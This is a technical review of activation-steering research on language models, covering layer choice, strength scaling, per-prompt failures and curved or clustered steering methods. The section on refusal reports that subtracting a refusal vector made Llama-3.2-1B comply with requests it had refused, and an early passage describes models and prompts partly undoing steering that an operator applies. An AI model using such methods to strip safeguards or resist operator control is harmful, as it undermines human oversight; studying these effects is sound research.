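Some models interrupt an answer that has gone wrong and start again while the steering is still active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested this with 38 requests for explanations, using steering vectors for unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation. The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of about 4,900 steered answers. Four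 smaller Llama and Gemma models did so in fewer than 1%, and no model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering.

Reading the off-topic text can prompt the model to correct itself, even if it does not detect the steering vector. An unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B, given the off-topic openings, restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% with steering. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% with steering. Continued steering made correction harder.

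What happens after a restart is less clear. Steered continuations of the model's own corrections scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for continuations of an ordinary on-topic opening. The wording of a correction may keep the model on topic better, or when the model corrects itself, it may engage some internal process that resists the steering vector.

Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting increased the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. A line in the prompt can therefore partly undo steering that an operator wants. Without such an instruction, explicit correction is too rare to explain much of the variation between prompts. But the judge counted only explicit restarts, so the true recovery rate may be higher.

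## How the effect depends on the layer

Every layer after the point of intervention processes the steered activation and can amplify, redirect or cancel the added vector. Adding the vector at a later layer leaves fewer layers to alter it, but also less computation for it to influence.

### What later layers do to the vector

Steering at the last layer is close to adding a fixed amount to the scores of particular tokens. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors, one layer at a time, to improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly raised the probability that an answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, produced about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy. The vector one layer earlier worked mostly through the last layer's feed-forward step.

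Such a bonus goes to the same tokens on every prompt, so on a lettered question it cannot favour whichever letter marks the target answer. Favouring that letter requires non-linear later layers, which also make the effect less uniform. Sinii and colleagues found that one layer above the intervention, the activation changed in nearly the same direction for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The similarity fell over the following layers but stayed above 0.3 and recovered near the output.

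The change can also grow or shrink as it passes through later layers. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the angle between steered and unsteered activations widened from about 12° at the steered layer to over 40° at the last. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports the opposite for diffusion language models, which mostly corrected changes made at layer 6 before the final layers, unless the changes were extreme.

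Steering at an early layer can reverse the intended effect. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) built vectors from sentences like "give the child the ball" and "give the ball to the child" to make Llama-2-13B prefer one structure or the other. At layer 10, vectors for opposite structures often pushed the model the same way. At the layers they tested from 15 upwards, each vector pushed the model towards its intended structure for all 22 verbs.

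The best depth for steering differs between models. When Raj searched for the best layer for seven behaviours, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B all responded best at 35% to 52% of their depth, and Qwen2.5 7B at 63% to 70%. The best layer also varied a little between behaviours. In Llama 2, it was layer 11 for survival instinct, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 13 for the other five.

### Billa's accessibility profile

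Finding the best layer by trial and error is slow. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to predict the best layer from three measurements taken at each layer of the unsteered model.

The main measurement uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a middle layer's activation, as if that layer were the last. Billa used prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and counted how often the correct token got the highest score.

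Billa then trained a small neural network at each layer to correct the activation before applying the output matrix. If this nonlinear probe recovers the answer where the logit lens does not, the activation contains useful information that the output matrix cannot yet decode.

The third measurement is sensitivity. Billa added ten random vectors, each 1% as long as the activation, and measured how far the final logits moved per unit of added length. Billa interprets high sensitivity as a sign that a layer is unstable and that steering there will have unpredictable effects.

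The two accuracy measurements define three regimes:

- If the nonlinear probe fails, the layer does not yet represent the concept, and no steering method will work.
- If the probe succeeds but the logit lens fails, the concept is present in a nonlinear form. A difference of means will fail, though a nonlinear method might work.
- If the logit lens succeeds, a difference of means will work.

Billa's main tests used Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers. The table gives its own accuracy on five kinds of task, followed by the best accuracy that the lens and the probe reached at any layer:

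| Task | Example | Model | Logit lens | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, | 78% | 71% | 95% |
| Arithmetic | 2 + 5 = | 66% | 69% | 90% |
| Word transformation | The opposite of hot is | 62% | 51% | 65% |
| Analogy | hot is to cold as big is to | 72% | 45% | 63% |
| Geography | Paris is the capital of | 60% | 28% | 100% |

Logit-lens accuracy was zero on all five tasks up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The probe was often accurate at much earlier layers, reaching 91% on sequences at layer 5.

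The probe's results are hard to interpret because it did better than the model on four of the five tasks. The model may represent an answer without outputting it. For example, Gemma continues "The capital of England is" with "a city of contrasts", and a probe trained on one-word answers would correct that. But the probe may also have learned facts or answer patterns from its training prompts. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the layer already represents the answer, which makes it harder to tell whether a concept is absent or present in nonlinear form.

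### How well the profile predicts steering

To test the profile, Billa chose one target answer for each task, such as "Spanish" for geography. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activation on prompts with that answer and the mean on the rest. Billa added this vector to the activations on the other prompts and measured the change in the target's probability.

Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, logit-lens accuracy and the steering effect had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the task. But both rise with depth, and anything else that rises with depth would also correlate with steering. Controlling for layer number reduced the pooled correlation to 0.51. Even that may overstate the relationship, because the control removes only a linear trend, while both quantities stay near zero for most of the model and then jump. Two curves that jump at about the same depth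 remain correlated after this correction, whatever caused the jumps.

Sensitivity had a pooled correlation of −0.71 with the steering effect. On arithmetic the correlation was −0.99, stronger than the logit lens's. But Billa measured sensitivity per unit length of the added vector, and activations usually get longer in later layers. A vector of the same length is then smaller relative to the activation, so sensitivity can fall in later layers even if those layers are no more stable.

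Predicting which concepts will respond to steering at all is more useful. Billa built 25 families of prompts with a uniform design. Each family had two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, with about 22 items per answer and the same number of templates. Across the families Billa could test (23 or 24 per model), a family's peak logit-lens accuracy predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma, peak lens accuracy was 41% on continents, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20. Peak accuracy was 0% on ancient or modern objects, and steering had no effect.

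Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens cannot read at all. Among families with a peak above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each figure is based on only 9 to 14 families.

Among task families of mixed design, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Billa attributes this to differences in the number of possible answers, the number of prompts behind each vector and the wording. The uniform families show that the logit lens is informative when these things are equal. But the behaviours people want to steer differ in these ways, so the 0.18 figure may be the better guide for comparing behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal.

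A model's accuracy without steering might predict steering success as well as peak lens accuracy does. The lens decoded the answer on 47% to 95% of the prompts that Gemma answered correctly, depending on the task, and on at most 17% of those Gemma got wrong. Peak lens accuracy may therefore mostly measure whether the model can do the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reported that accuracy without steering correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with steering success across 12 tasks.

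The lens worked well for choosing a layer on Billa's five original tasks. On four of them, steering at the layer where the lens peaked gave at least 99% of the best available effect. On geography, the lens peaked at the final layer, where steering did almost nothing, and Billa had to exclude that layer to find the right one.

All of this covers only single-token answers. Billa proposes applying the lens to the first token of a longer answer or to each token in turn, but has not tested either systematically. A sycophantic reply has no single correct token to look for with the lens.

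### Failures on single prompts

Billa also sorted individual failures into types. For prompts on which the model's top answer was not the target, Billa took five measurements at the layer with the highest lens accuracy and grouped similar prompts with a clustering algorithm. The shares are ranges over three tasks:

| Failure type | Share of failures | Typical measurements | Billa's interpretation |
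|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | Activation lies on the negative side of the steering vector | The model does not encode the concept for this prompt |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Same as on successful prompts | The correct token ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | High sensitivity, far from the average activation | The layer is unstable, so try a neighbouring one |
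| Low engagement | about 10% | Low sensitivity, little of the concept | The model does not process the prompt |

The most common type may have a more ordinary explanation. The vector points from prompts with other answers towards prompts with the target answer, so a prompt with another answer will tend to lie on the negative side before steering, which is meant to move it to the positive side. Its negative position shows how far the prompt has to move, but not that the model lacks the knowledge.

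The types also describe failures after they happen. Predicting failure would require knowing how often prompts with the same measurements succeed. These five measurements cannot help predict "indistinguishable" failures. The scheme also cannot identify anti-steerable prompts, because it treats a prompt that moved slightly towards the target the same as one that moved away.

### Why refusal responds earlier than facts

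Researchers often steer at the middle layer by default. In Billa's experiments, this worked for refusal but not for factual answers. Subtracting a refusal vector from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's activations had a strong effect from the middle layer (8 of 16) upwards. At layer 13, it made the model comply with requests it had refused, while at layer 0 the model's answers did not change.

To test steering on facts, Billa tried to change "London" to "Paris". Steering at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, halfway through the model, had no effect. Steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering had no effect at layer 8 but cleanly switched the answer to Paris at layer 13.

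Billa's explanation is that the refusal direction is already accessible in the middle of the model, where a classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests with 98.8% accuracy. That cannot be the whole reason, because on the five factual and verbal tasks, a trained classifier separated target from non-target prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including layers where steering had no effect. Billa uses that result to argue that separability is a poor predictor of steering, yet relies on separability to explain refusal.

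Nadaf's experiments with function vectors suggest a better explanation. A function vector captures a task, such as "give the opposite", instead of an answer, such as "cold". Each was the difference between the mean activations on prompts with worked examples and on prompts without them. In six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, these vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens decoded the answers only at layers 28 to 32. Projecting the vectors themselves through the output matrix gave incoherent lists of tokens, even for vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time.

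A vector that encodes an instruction has to be added early enough for later layers to carry it out. A vector for "Paris" needs no further processing, and if it is added early, later layers may overwrite it when they retrieve the capital of England from the prompt. Refusal is more like an instruction, because the model has to select refusal and then generate wording that suits the request. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ most at an intermediate depth, which is consistent with the model selecting refusal partway through its layers.

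This explanation remains untested, because Billa steered refusal and facts in different models and Nadaf did not study refusal. A direct test would add a vector for "Paris", a vector for "name the capital" and a refusal vector to the same model at every layer.

Nadaf's results also limit Billa's rule that steering fails where the answer cannot be decoded with the lens. Of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked in 10 where the answer could not be decoded at any layer, and failed in 3 where it could. The lens and steering results matched in the other 59, so the lens is still a reasonable guide to which tasks will respond. For instruction-like vectors, though, the layers where the answer can be decoded are at the opposite end of the model from those where steering works.

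### Layer and strength

Comparing layers at the same steering strength is difficult because activations grow with depth. *Angular Steering* reports that their norm grows exponentially in every model tested. A steering vector that is large relative to the activations at layer 5 may therefore be tiny relative to those at layer 25.

*Look Before You Steer* encountered this problem when steering with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few directions in a long list. The study selected features related to refusal and looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

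In Gemma-2-2B, 12% of features never reached that threshold at layer 20, and 27% never reached it at layer 22. The study excluded layer 24 from its main analysis because so many answers there became incoherent, which it attributes to stronger steering. The steering force was scaled to the typical activation length, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, so the same grid of coefficients produced about 2.5 times as much force.

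But the activation was also about 2.5 times longer, so the push was the same size relative to it. The push should therefore have crowded out no more of the prompt than at layer 22, according to the normalisation formula given earlier. Something else may have changed between the layers, such as how much computation was left to compensate for the push. This experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

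In the study's larger model, Gemma-2-9B, 3% of features missed the threshold at layer 20 and 46% missed it at layer 36. Again, the later features may be harder to steer, or the grid may have covered the wrong range for them.

There are at least three ways to equalise strength across layers, and they disagree. One can keep the length of the push constant, make it a constant fraction of the activation's length, or make it a constant fraction of the gap between examples with and without the behaviour. The table applies a push of length 15 to two layers with the activation lengths above and invented gaps:

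| | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation length | 75 | 188 |
| Gap between examples | 15 | 45 |
| Push as a share of the activation | 20% | 8% |
| Push as a share of the gap | 100% | 33% |

If the behaviour responds only at layer 22, the reason may be the layer or the weaker relative push at layer 24.

Raj reports strength as a fraction of the activation's length:

η = |α| m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector at that layer, after rescaling all behaviours to a common length, and r is the average length of an unsteered activation. This fraction tracked damage well. Across 56 interventions, its rank correlation with the loss in predicting ordinary text was 0.82. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes further and scales each push to the length of the individual token's activation.

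*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues for measuring a push against the gap between emotional and neutral examples instead of against the activation's length. At layers 22 to 24 of its vision-language model, activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the gaps had lengths of 33 to 59. A push as long as the activation would have been about seven times as long as any gap in the data. Comparing the push with the activation is more informative about damage, while comparing it with the gap shows how far the push goes beyond differences that occur naturally.

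Billa's comparison between layers has a similar weakness. The main tests added each layer's difference vector at its natural length, so a longer vector might have worked at the middle layer. Nadaf tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 at each layer, which may be one reason early layers did so much better in that study.

The safest approach is to search over layer and strength together. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for many concepts and found that some could be steered over a broad range of settings, while others worked well only in one narrow range. The paper argues that tests at a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a good setting exists elsewhere. It also uses the geometry of the training activations to choose promising layers before steering, as does *TopoSteer* (2026). Some concepts still scored poorly at the best setting found,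 so a bad choice of layer does not explain every failure.

### The best layer for each prompt

Even a thorough search gives one layer for the whole dataset, and that layer may be wrong for many of its prompts. Gadgil and colleagues first showed that this is possible with a tiny invented model. Activations have two numbers, and any negative number becomes zero between layer 1 and layer 2. The difference-of-means vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. For two prompts, the score for the target behaviour is:

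| Layer 1 activation | No steering | Steering at layer 1 | Steering at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Each prompt improves at one layer and gets worse at the other. For the prompt at (0, −8), steering at layer 1 makes the second number more negative, but that number becomes zero anyway, so only the helpful change to the first number has an effect. At layer 2, the change to the second number remains, which at first lowers the score and raises it only once it is large. The prompt at (0, 16) starts high enough to benefit from that rise.

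Gadgil and colleagues then steered real models at every layer and fitted a slope for each prompt, on the 13 two-option datasets described earlier. Choosing the best layer for each prompt raised average steerability by 55% in Llama 2 7B Chat and 86% in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, compared with the best fixed layer. Each prompt's best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

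Those gains are an upper limit, because they rely on trying every layer and knowing the target answer. For a usable method, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from a numerical summary of the prompt's text. On new prompts, the results were:

| Model | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Slope above zero, fixed layer | Slope above zero, predicted layer |
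|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.99 | 52% | 78% |

The predictor raised steerability by 19% in Llama, roughly a third of the upper limit, and by 12% in Qwen 1.5, roughly a seventh. The predictor can help even when it misses a prompt's best layer, because the second- and third-best layers also work better than the fixed layer on average. In Qwen3-32B the improvement was much larger, and more than half of the prompts that had failed to respond as intended must have failed because of the layer.

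Part of the rise in steerability may come from longer steering vectors. The slope measures the effect per unit of α, and vector length differs between layers, so a layer with a longer vector can produce a steeper slope even if the prompt is no more responsive. But a longer vector cannot by itself turn a small negative effect into a positive one, so the fall in reversals is better evidence that the layer matters.

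The predictor may also be correcting for answer letters. If the vector favours A at one layer and B at another, a network that can infer the target option from the question could select the layer that favours that option's letter. Comparing the layers selected when the target is A with those selected when it is B would test this. Full answers have no letters, and for these the share of prompts that responded mostly rose by less. In Llama 2, it rose from 48% to 56% on safety and from 64% to 65% on truthfulness. In Qwen3-32B, however, it rose from 52% to 77% on truthfulness.

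## Whether one direction fits every prompt

Choosing a better layer or strength still leaves the vector pointing the same way on every prompt. That can only work reliably if four things are true:

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The model encodes the behaviour along a direction | No fixed vector steers the behaviour well |
| The direction is the same in every context | The vector works on some kinds of prompt and fails or reverses on others |
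| The training examples recover the direction | The vector pushes towards something else, such as an answer letter, and better examples would fix it |
| Moving along the direction causes the behaviour | A classifier can read the behaviour from the activations, but steering does not change it |

The linear representation hypothesis is mainly about whether models encode features as directions. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which models encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong version, in which they encode nearly all features that way. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. Steering needs only the weak version to hold for the behaviour in question, but it also needs the direction to stay the same across contexts.

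A model can represent a concept neatly even when no single direction fits every prompt. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost the opposite way from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps around the circle add up to zero, so their average is also zero and can't be used as a vector for "one day later".

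### Opposed directions and their mean

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and only the second affects the behaviour. On half the training questions, a higher second number means more of the behaviour, and the activations for the target answer and its opposite differ by (1, 4). On the other half, a lower second number means more of the behaviour, and the difference is (1, −4). The difference-of-means vector is then (1, 0), so adding it doesn't change the behaviour on any prompt. A vector from the first half alone would work on similar prompts and have the opposite effect on the rest.

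If the two groups make up 70% and 30% of the questions, the vector is (1, 1.6). Steering then has a positive average effect, but 30% of prompts are anti-steerable.

At a model's last layer, a single direction can't fit every lettered question if the target answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, because favouring A over B requires the opposite change from favouring B over A. If the target answer is A on half the questions and B on the other half, the two directions cancel when combined into one vector. A vector at a middle layer avoids this only if the model represents the behaviour there separately from the answer's letter.

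### Seven ways to build the vector

A steering vector may fail because of its training examples, or because there is no single direction for them to recover. To investigate this, Braun and colleagues built vectors for 36 behaviours in seven ways, all at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun's thesis analyses largely the same experiments in more detail, so it is not an independent replication.

The positive and negative training texts could differ in three ways: the answer at the end, an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and five worked examples that did the same. Using one, two or all three gives seven combinations. When the text did not include an answer, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it at a strength of 1 on new questions without added instructions or examples.

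All seven methods had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the method, 29% to 43% of test prompts moved the wrong way. On the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was 2.12 to 3.15 logits, and 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the prompts moved the wrong way, and some methods had a negative average effect.

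The vectors that different methods produced for the same behaviour had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Even so, datasets that were easy to steer with one method were mostly easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations in steerability between methods exceeded 0.8. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data cannot fix this.

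This conclusion is better supported for whole datasets than for single prompts. When Braun compared the methods prompt by prompt, the correlations were much more mixed. The vectors built from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others, so prompts that responded better to one vector tended to respond worse to another. A prompt can therefore be anti-steerable with one vector and respond well to a different vector for the same behaviour. If each of the seven vectors failed independently on a third of prompts, about one prompt in 2,200 would fail with all seven. Real failures are not independent, and nobody appears to have counted the prompts that fail with every vector.

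All seven methods also used the same two-option questions, so a fault in the questions would affect every vector. Having too few questions is a less likely explanation. In most datasets, the standard method's vectors from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with its vector from 500. The 150 questions came from the same 500, which raises the similarity slightly.

### Directional agreement and separation

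Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a dataset can be steered. The first is directional agreement:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(Δᵢ, v)

Here Δᵢ is the difference between the two activations for question i, and v is the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts.

When the differences point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel, so their mean, the steering vector, is short. If the differences all have the same length, the ratio of that length to the length of the steering vector equals 1 divided by the agreement. In Braun's data, the ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable, which implies agreement of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical training question's difference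 is about 60° away from the steering vector.

Within each dataset, the lengths varied little relative to their mean, and this variation was similar in steerable and unsteerable datasets. Braun infers that the main problem is inconsistent direction, not inconsistent length.

However, low agreement can have two causes, only one of which is a problem for steering, and the agreement score doesn't distinguish between them. In the example above, the differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) each have a cosine similarity of 0.24 with their mean, (1, 0). If the second number represents the behaviour, that mean is useless for steering. But if the first number represents the behaviour and the second reflects irrelevant details of each question, the mean is the ideal steering vector.

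Directional agreement is useful for comparing datasets whose training texts have the same format, but not for choosing between formats. Adding instructions to the training texts made the differences agree much more closely. With instructions and no appended answer, vectors from only ten pairs had a similarity above 0.95 in most datasets, yet these vectors steered no better than the others. This is probably because every positive text contains the same instruction, so all the differences include the instruction's effect.

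The second predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues project each activation onto the vector and compute

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two groups and σ₊ and σ₋ their standard deviations. Suppose the means are 1 and −1 and both groups are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and only 2% of positive examples fall on the negative side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and 31% do. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer reversals.

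Separation between the two groups means little unless it is along the steering vector. Braun also trained classifiers to find other directions that separate the groups, and the groups had little or no overlap along these directions, even on datasets where steering worked badly. But each classifier had only 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. When there are more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

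These are correlations in one model on one type of question. Braun notes that agreement, separation and successful steering may all result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Nobody can yet manipulate that representation directly to test the idea.

More importantly, both predictors give one number for a whole dataset, so every prompt in it gets the same forecast. If steering has the opposite of its intended effect on half the prompts, even a perfect forecast of that rate would not show which ones.

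### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the outcome on a single prompt is hard to predict even when the vector points in roughly the right direction. They define an ideal shift for each prompt, from the activation that produces the ordinary answer to one that produces a fluent answer showing the concept. A real steering vector has one part along this shift and another perpendicular to it. They argue that the perpendicular part can make the concept appear sooner or later, depending on its direction. The hypothesis is named after a cylinder whose axis is the ideal shift, with the perpendicular part pointing to some angle around it.

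The perpendicular part matters because concepts overlap. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more concepts than that, some must overlap, and moving towards one also moves the activation along others. Gao and colleagues write the ideal shift as a sum of contributions from all the concepts:

v_d = Σᵢ αᵢ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the direction of concept i and αᵢ is its contribution. With more than d concepts, many sets of contributions produce the same sum. They use this to prove that the ideal shift and the steering vector do not together determine which perpendicular directions help.

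The proof does not rule out prediction from other information. A model computes its answer from the whole activation, and two prompts with the same ideal shift can start from different activations. A predictor that uses the starting activation could therefore succeed where one that uses only the two vectors fails.

To test the idea, Gao and colleagues steered models towards 100 concepts. For every pair of test prompts, they estimated the two ideal shifts from activations and measured how similar they were. They then compared this similarity with the gap between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. If prompts with similar ideal shifts responded alike, the correlation would be clearly negative. At layer 9 of Gemma-2B-IT it was −0.034, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. They report the same pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 14B.

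Noise may have weakened the correlation. The strength at which a concept first appears depends on a judge's label for a single short answer at each strength. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 94% of 102 answers, but one wrong label can still change this measured strength.

This result is compatible with the finding that directional agreement predicts steerability. Suppose 10% of prompts reverse in a dataset with an agreement of 0.5, and 45% reverse in one with an agreement of 0.25. If the reversals within each dataset are unrelated to direction, agreement ranks the datasets correctly, but similarity between prompts does not predict which ones reverse. The studies also measured different outcomes. Braun and colleagues used logit differences on two-option questions, while Gao and colleagues used free text.

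The result is harder to reconcile with Braun's explanation. If steering fails on a prompt because the prompt needs a different direction, two prompts that need nearly the same direction should succeed or fail together. Gao and colleagues found almost no sign of this. But comparing prompts with each other is an indirect test, because two prompts can need very different directions that both lie 60° from the steering vector, and so respond alike. A more informative test would measure the angle between each prompt's ideal shift and the steering vector, and check whether it predicts the effect of steering on that prompt. Gao and colleagues did relate this angle to steerability, but only across concepts, and with a formula whose exponents they chose to maximise the correlation.

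The evidence for the cylinder itself is weaker than the evidence against prediction from similarity:

- For each prompt, the researchers optimised vectors of 20 different lengths and found that three directions captured 95% of the variation among them. But each optimisation started from a scaled copy of the same difference vector, so much of the variation would lie along one line anyway.
- They then measured how badly the model predicted the target answer as they moved around the cylinder. Moving along the axis changed the average loss by 6.05, while changing the angle around it changed the loss by only 0.51. That is more than the 0.07 they found with random directions, but it is a small effect.
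- Shrinking the perpendicular part of a steering vector delayed both the concept and the breakdown of the text. This also made the whole vector shorter, and a weaker push would delay both in any case.

Gao and colleagues themselves describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that cannot be verified directly.

### Curved paths

The general alternative to a fixed vector v is a vector field, which assigns each activation h its own direction v(h). One way to choose these directions is to follow the curve on which the activations lie. Suppose activations have the form (x, x²) and the behaviour increases with x. A step of (1, 1) moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Repeating that step leads to (2, 2), but the curve passes through (2, 4), so the second step should be (1, 3).

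Raval and colleagues find such paths with polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which in effect expands each activation to include products of its numbers, such as squares, and finds the main directions of variation. Their technique, Curveball steering, moves the activation in a straight line through the expanded space and maps the result back, which gives a curved path through the original space. It then restores any part of the activation that the expanded space did not capture.

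One paper argues that activation spaces are curved, but the distance ratios it reports are not good evidence of curvature on their own, because they compare lengths measured in two different spaces. The paper trained neural networks to compress activations into short codes. For pairs of activations, it divided the length of the shortest path through the data in the original space by the straight-line distance between the compressed codes. Many of the ratios were well above 1, but even a perfectly flat space would have a ratio of 2 if the codes halved every distance.

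The steering results are more useful. Raval and colleagues built vectors from 8,000 to 10,000 synthetic conversations per behaviour and tested two small models. The first four rows of the table give the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points, and the last four give the increase in a judge's score out of 100:

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, fixed | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, fixed | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
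|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

The curved method did better than the fixed vector on seven of the eight two-option comparisons. In open-ended answers, it was better on average in Phi (91 against 80) but much worse in Llama (28 against 49). On Phi's two-option questions, the fixed vector barely moved any of the four behaviours, although fixed vectors had large effects on the same model's open-ended answers. A poor choice of strength might explain this just as well as curvature does.

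Raval and colleagues also looked for regions that need different directions by grouping Llama's negative activations for corrigibility into clusters and computing a separate steering vector for each. These vectors pointed well away from the overall one and formed two distinct groups, as one would expect if a single vector is a compromise between different kinds of prompt. But corrigibility in Llama is also the only two-option case in which the fixed vector beat the curved method. The best direction can apparently differ between regions without the curved method steering better than a fixed vector.

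### Clustered directions

A simpler vector field uses a short list of directions. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) clusters the positive and negative activations separately, with two to six clusters on each side. It matches each negative cluster to a positive one so that the resulting directions are as similar to one another as possible. For each token the model writes, one version of the method picks the direction most closely aligned with the current activation, and another picks the direction using the nearest cluster.

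They steered selected attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, and tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score rewards answers that are both truthful and informative. The table compares the version that picks the most closely aligned direction with a fixed difference of means that also steers selected attention heads:

| Model | No steering | Fixed direction | Clustered directions |
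|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.572 |

Clustered directions improved scores by an average of 34.2% relative to no steering, and the fixed direction improved them by 16.2%. Much of this improvement comes from Gemma 2 2B, which scored very low without steering. Excluding that model, the averages are about 20% and 6%. The fixed direction was slightly better than clustered directions on two models, and a method that applies the same projections to every input beat both versions of IDEEA on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

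Wang and colleagues think clustering helps because truthful answers occupy several regions of activation space, including confident statements, careful hedges and refusals. One fixed shift may move every answer into the same region, which in chat models is often refusal. In Llama 2, the fixed direction raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, and the clustered directions lowered it to 15%. But a single fixed vector also lowered it, to 17%, when applied to a whole layer instead of selected heads, so avoiding uninformative answers does not require several directions.

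More freedom in choosing directions sometimes made steering worse. When Wang and colleagues let each input combine any positive cluster with any negative one, the score was lower on all six models than with the nearest-cluster version. Letting the number of clusters vary between heads lowered it further. Braun describes the same trade-off in general terms, saying that a fixed vector may be too simple to capture the change a behaviour needs, but a more flexible rule can fit chance patterns in the training data.

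The advantage also depends on the task. In a game where Llama 3 8B divided money between itself and a stranger, the fixed direction improved the target traits by 269% on average, and the two clustered versions by 262% and 292%.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Raval and colleagues reports how many prompts moved the wrong way. A higher average could come from stronger effects on prompts that already responded, with as many reversals as before. Running both methods on Tan and colleagues' datasets and fitting a slope for each prompt would show whether local directions make anti-steerable prompts move the right way.

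### Adapters that respond to context

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) steers without explicit directions. It uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train small additions to the weight matrices of the attention steps. The additions stay fixed after training, but their effect on the activations changes with the context because attention compares each token with the tokens before it. One set of additions works for many concepts, including some that did not appear in training.

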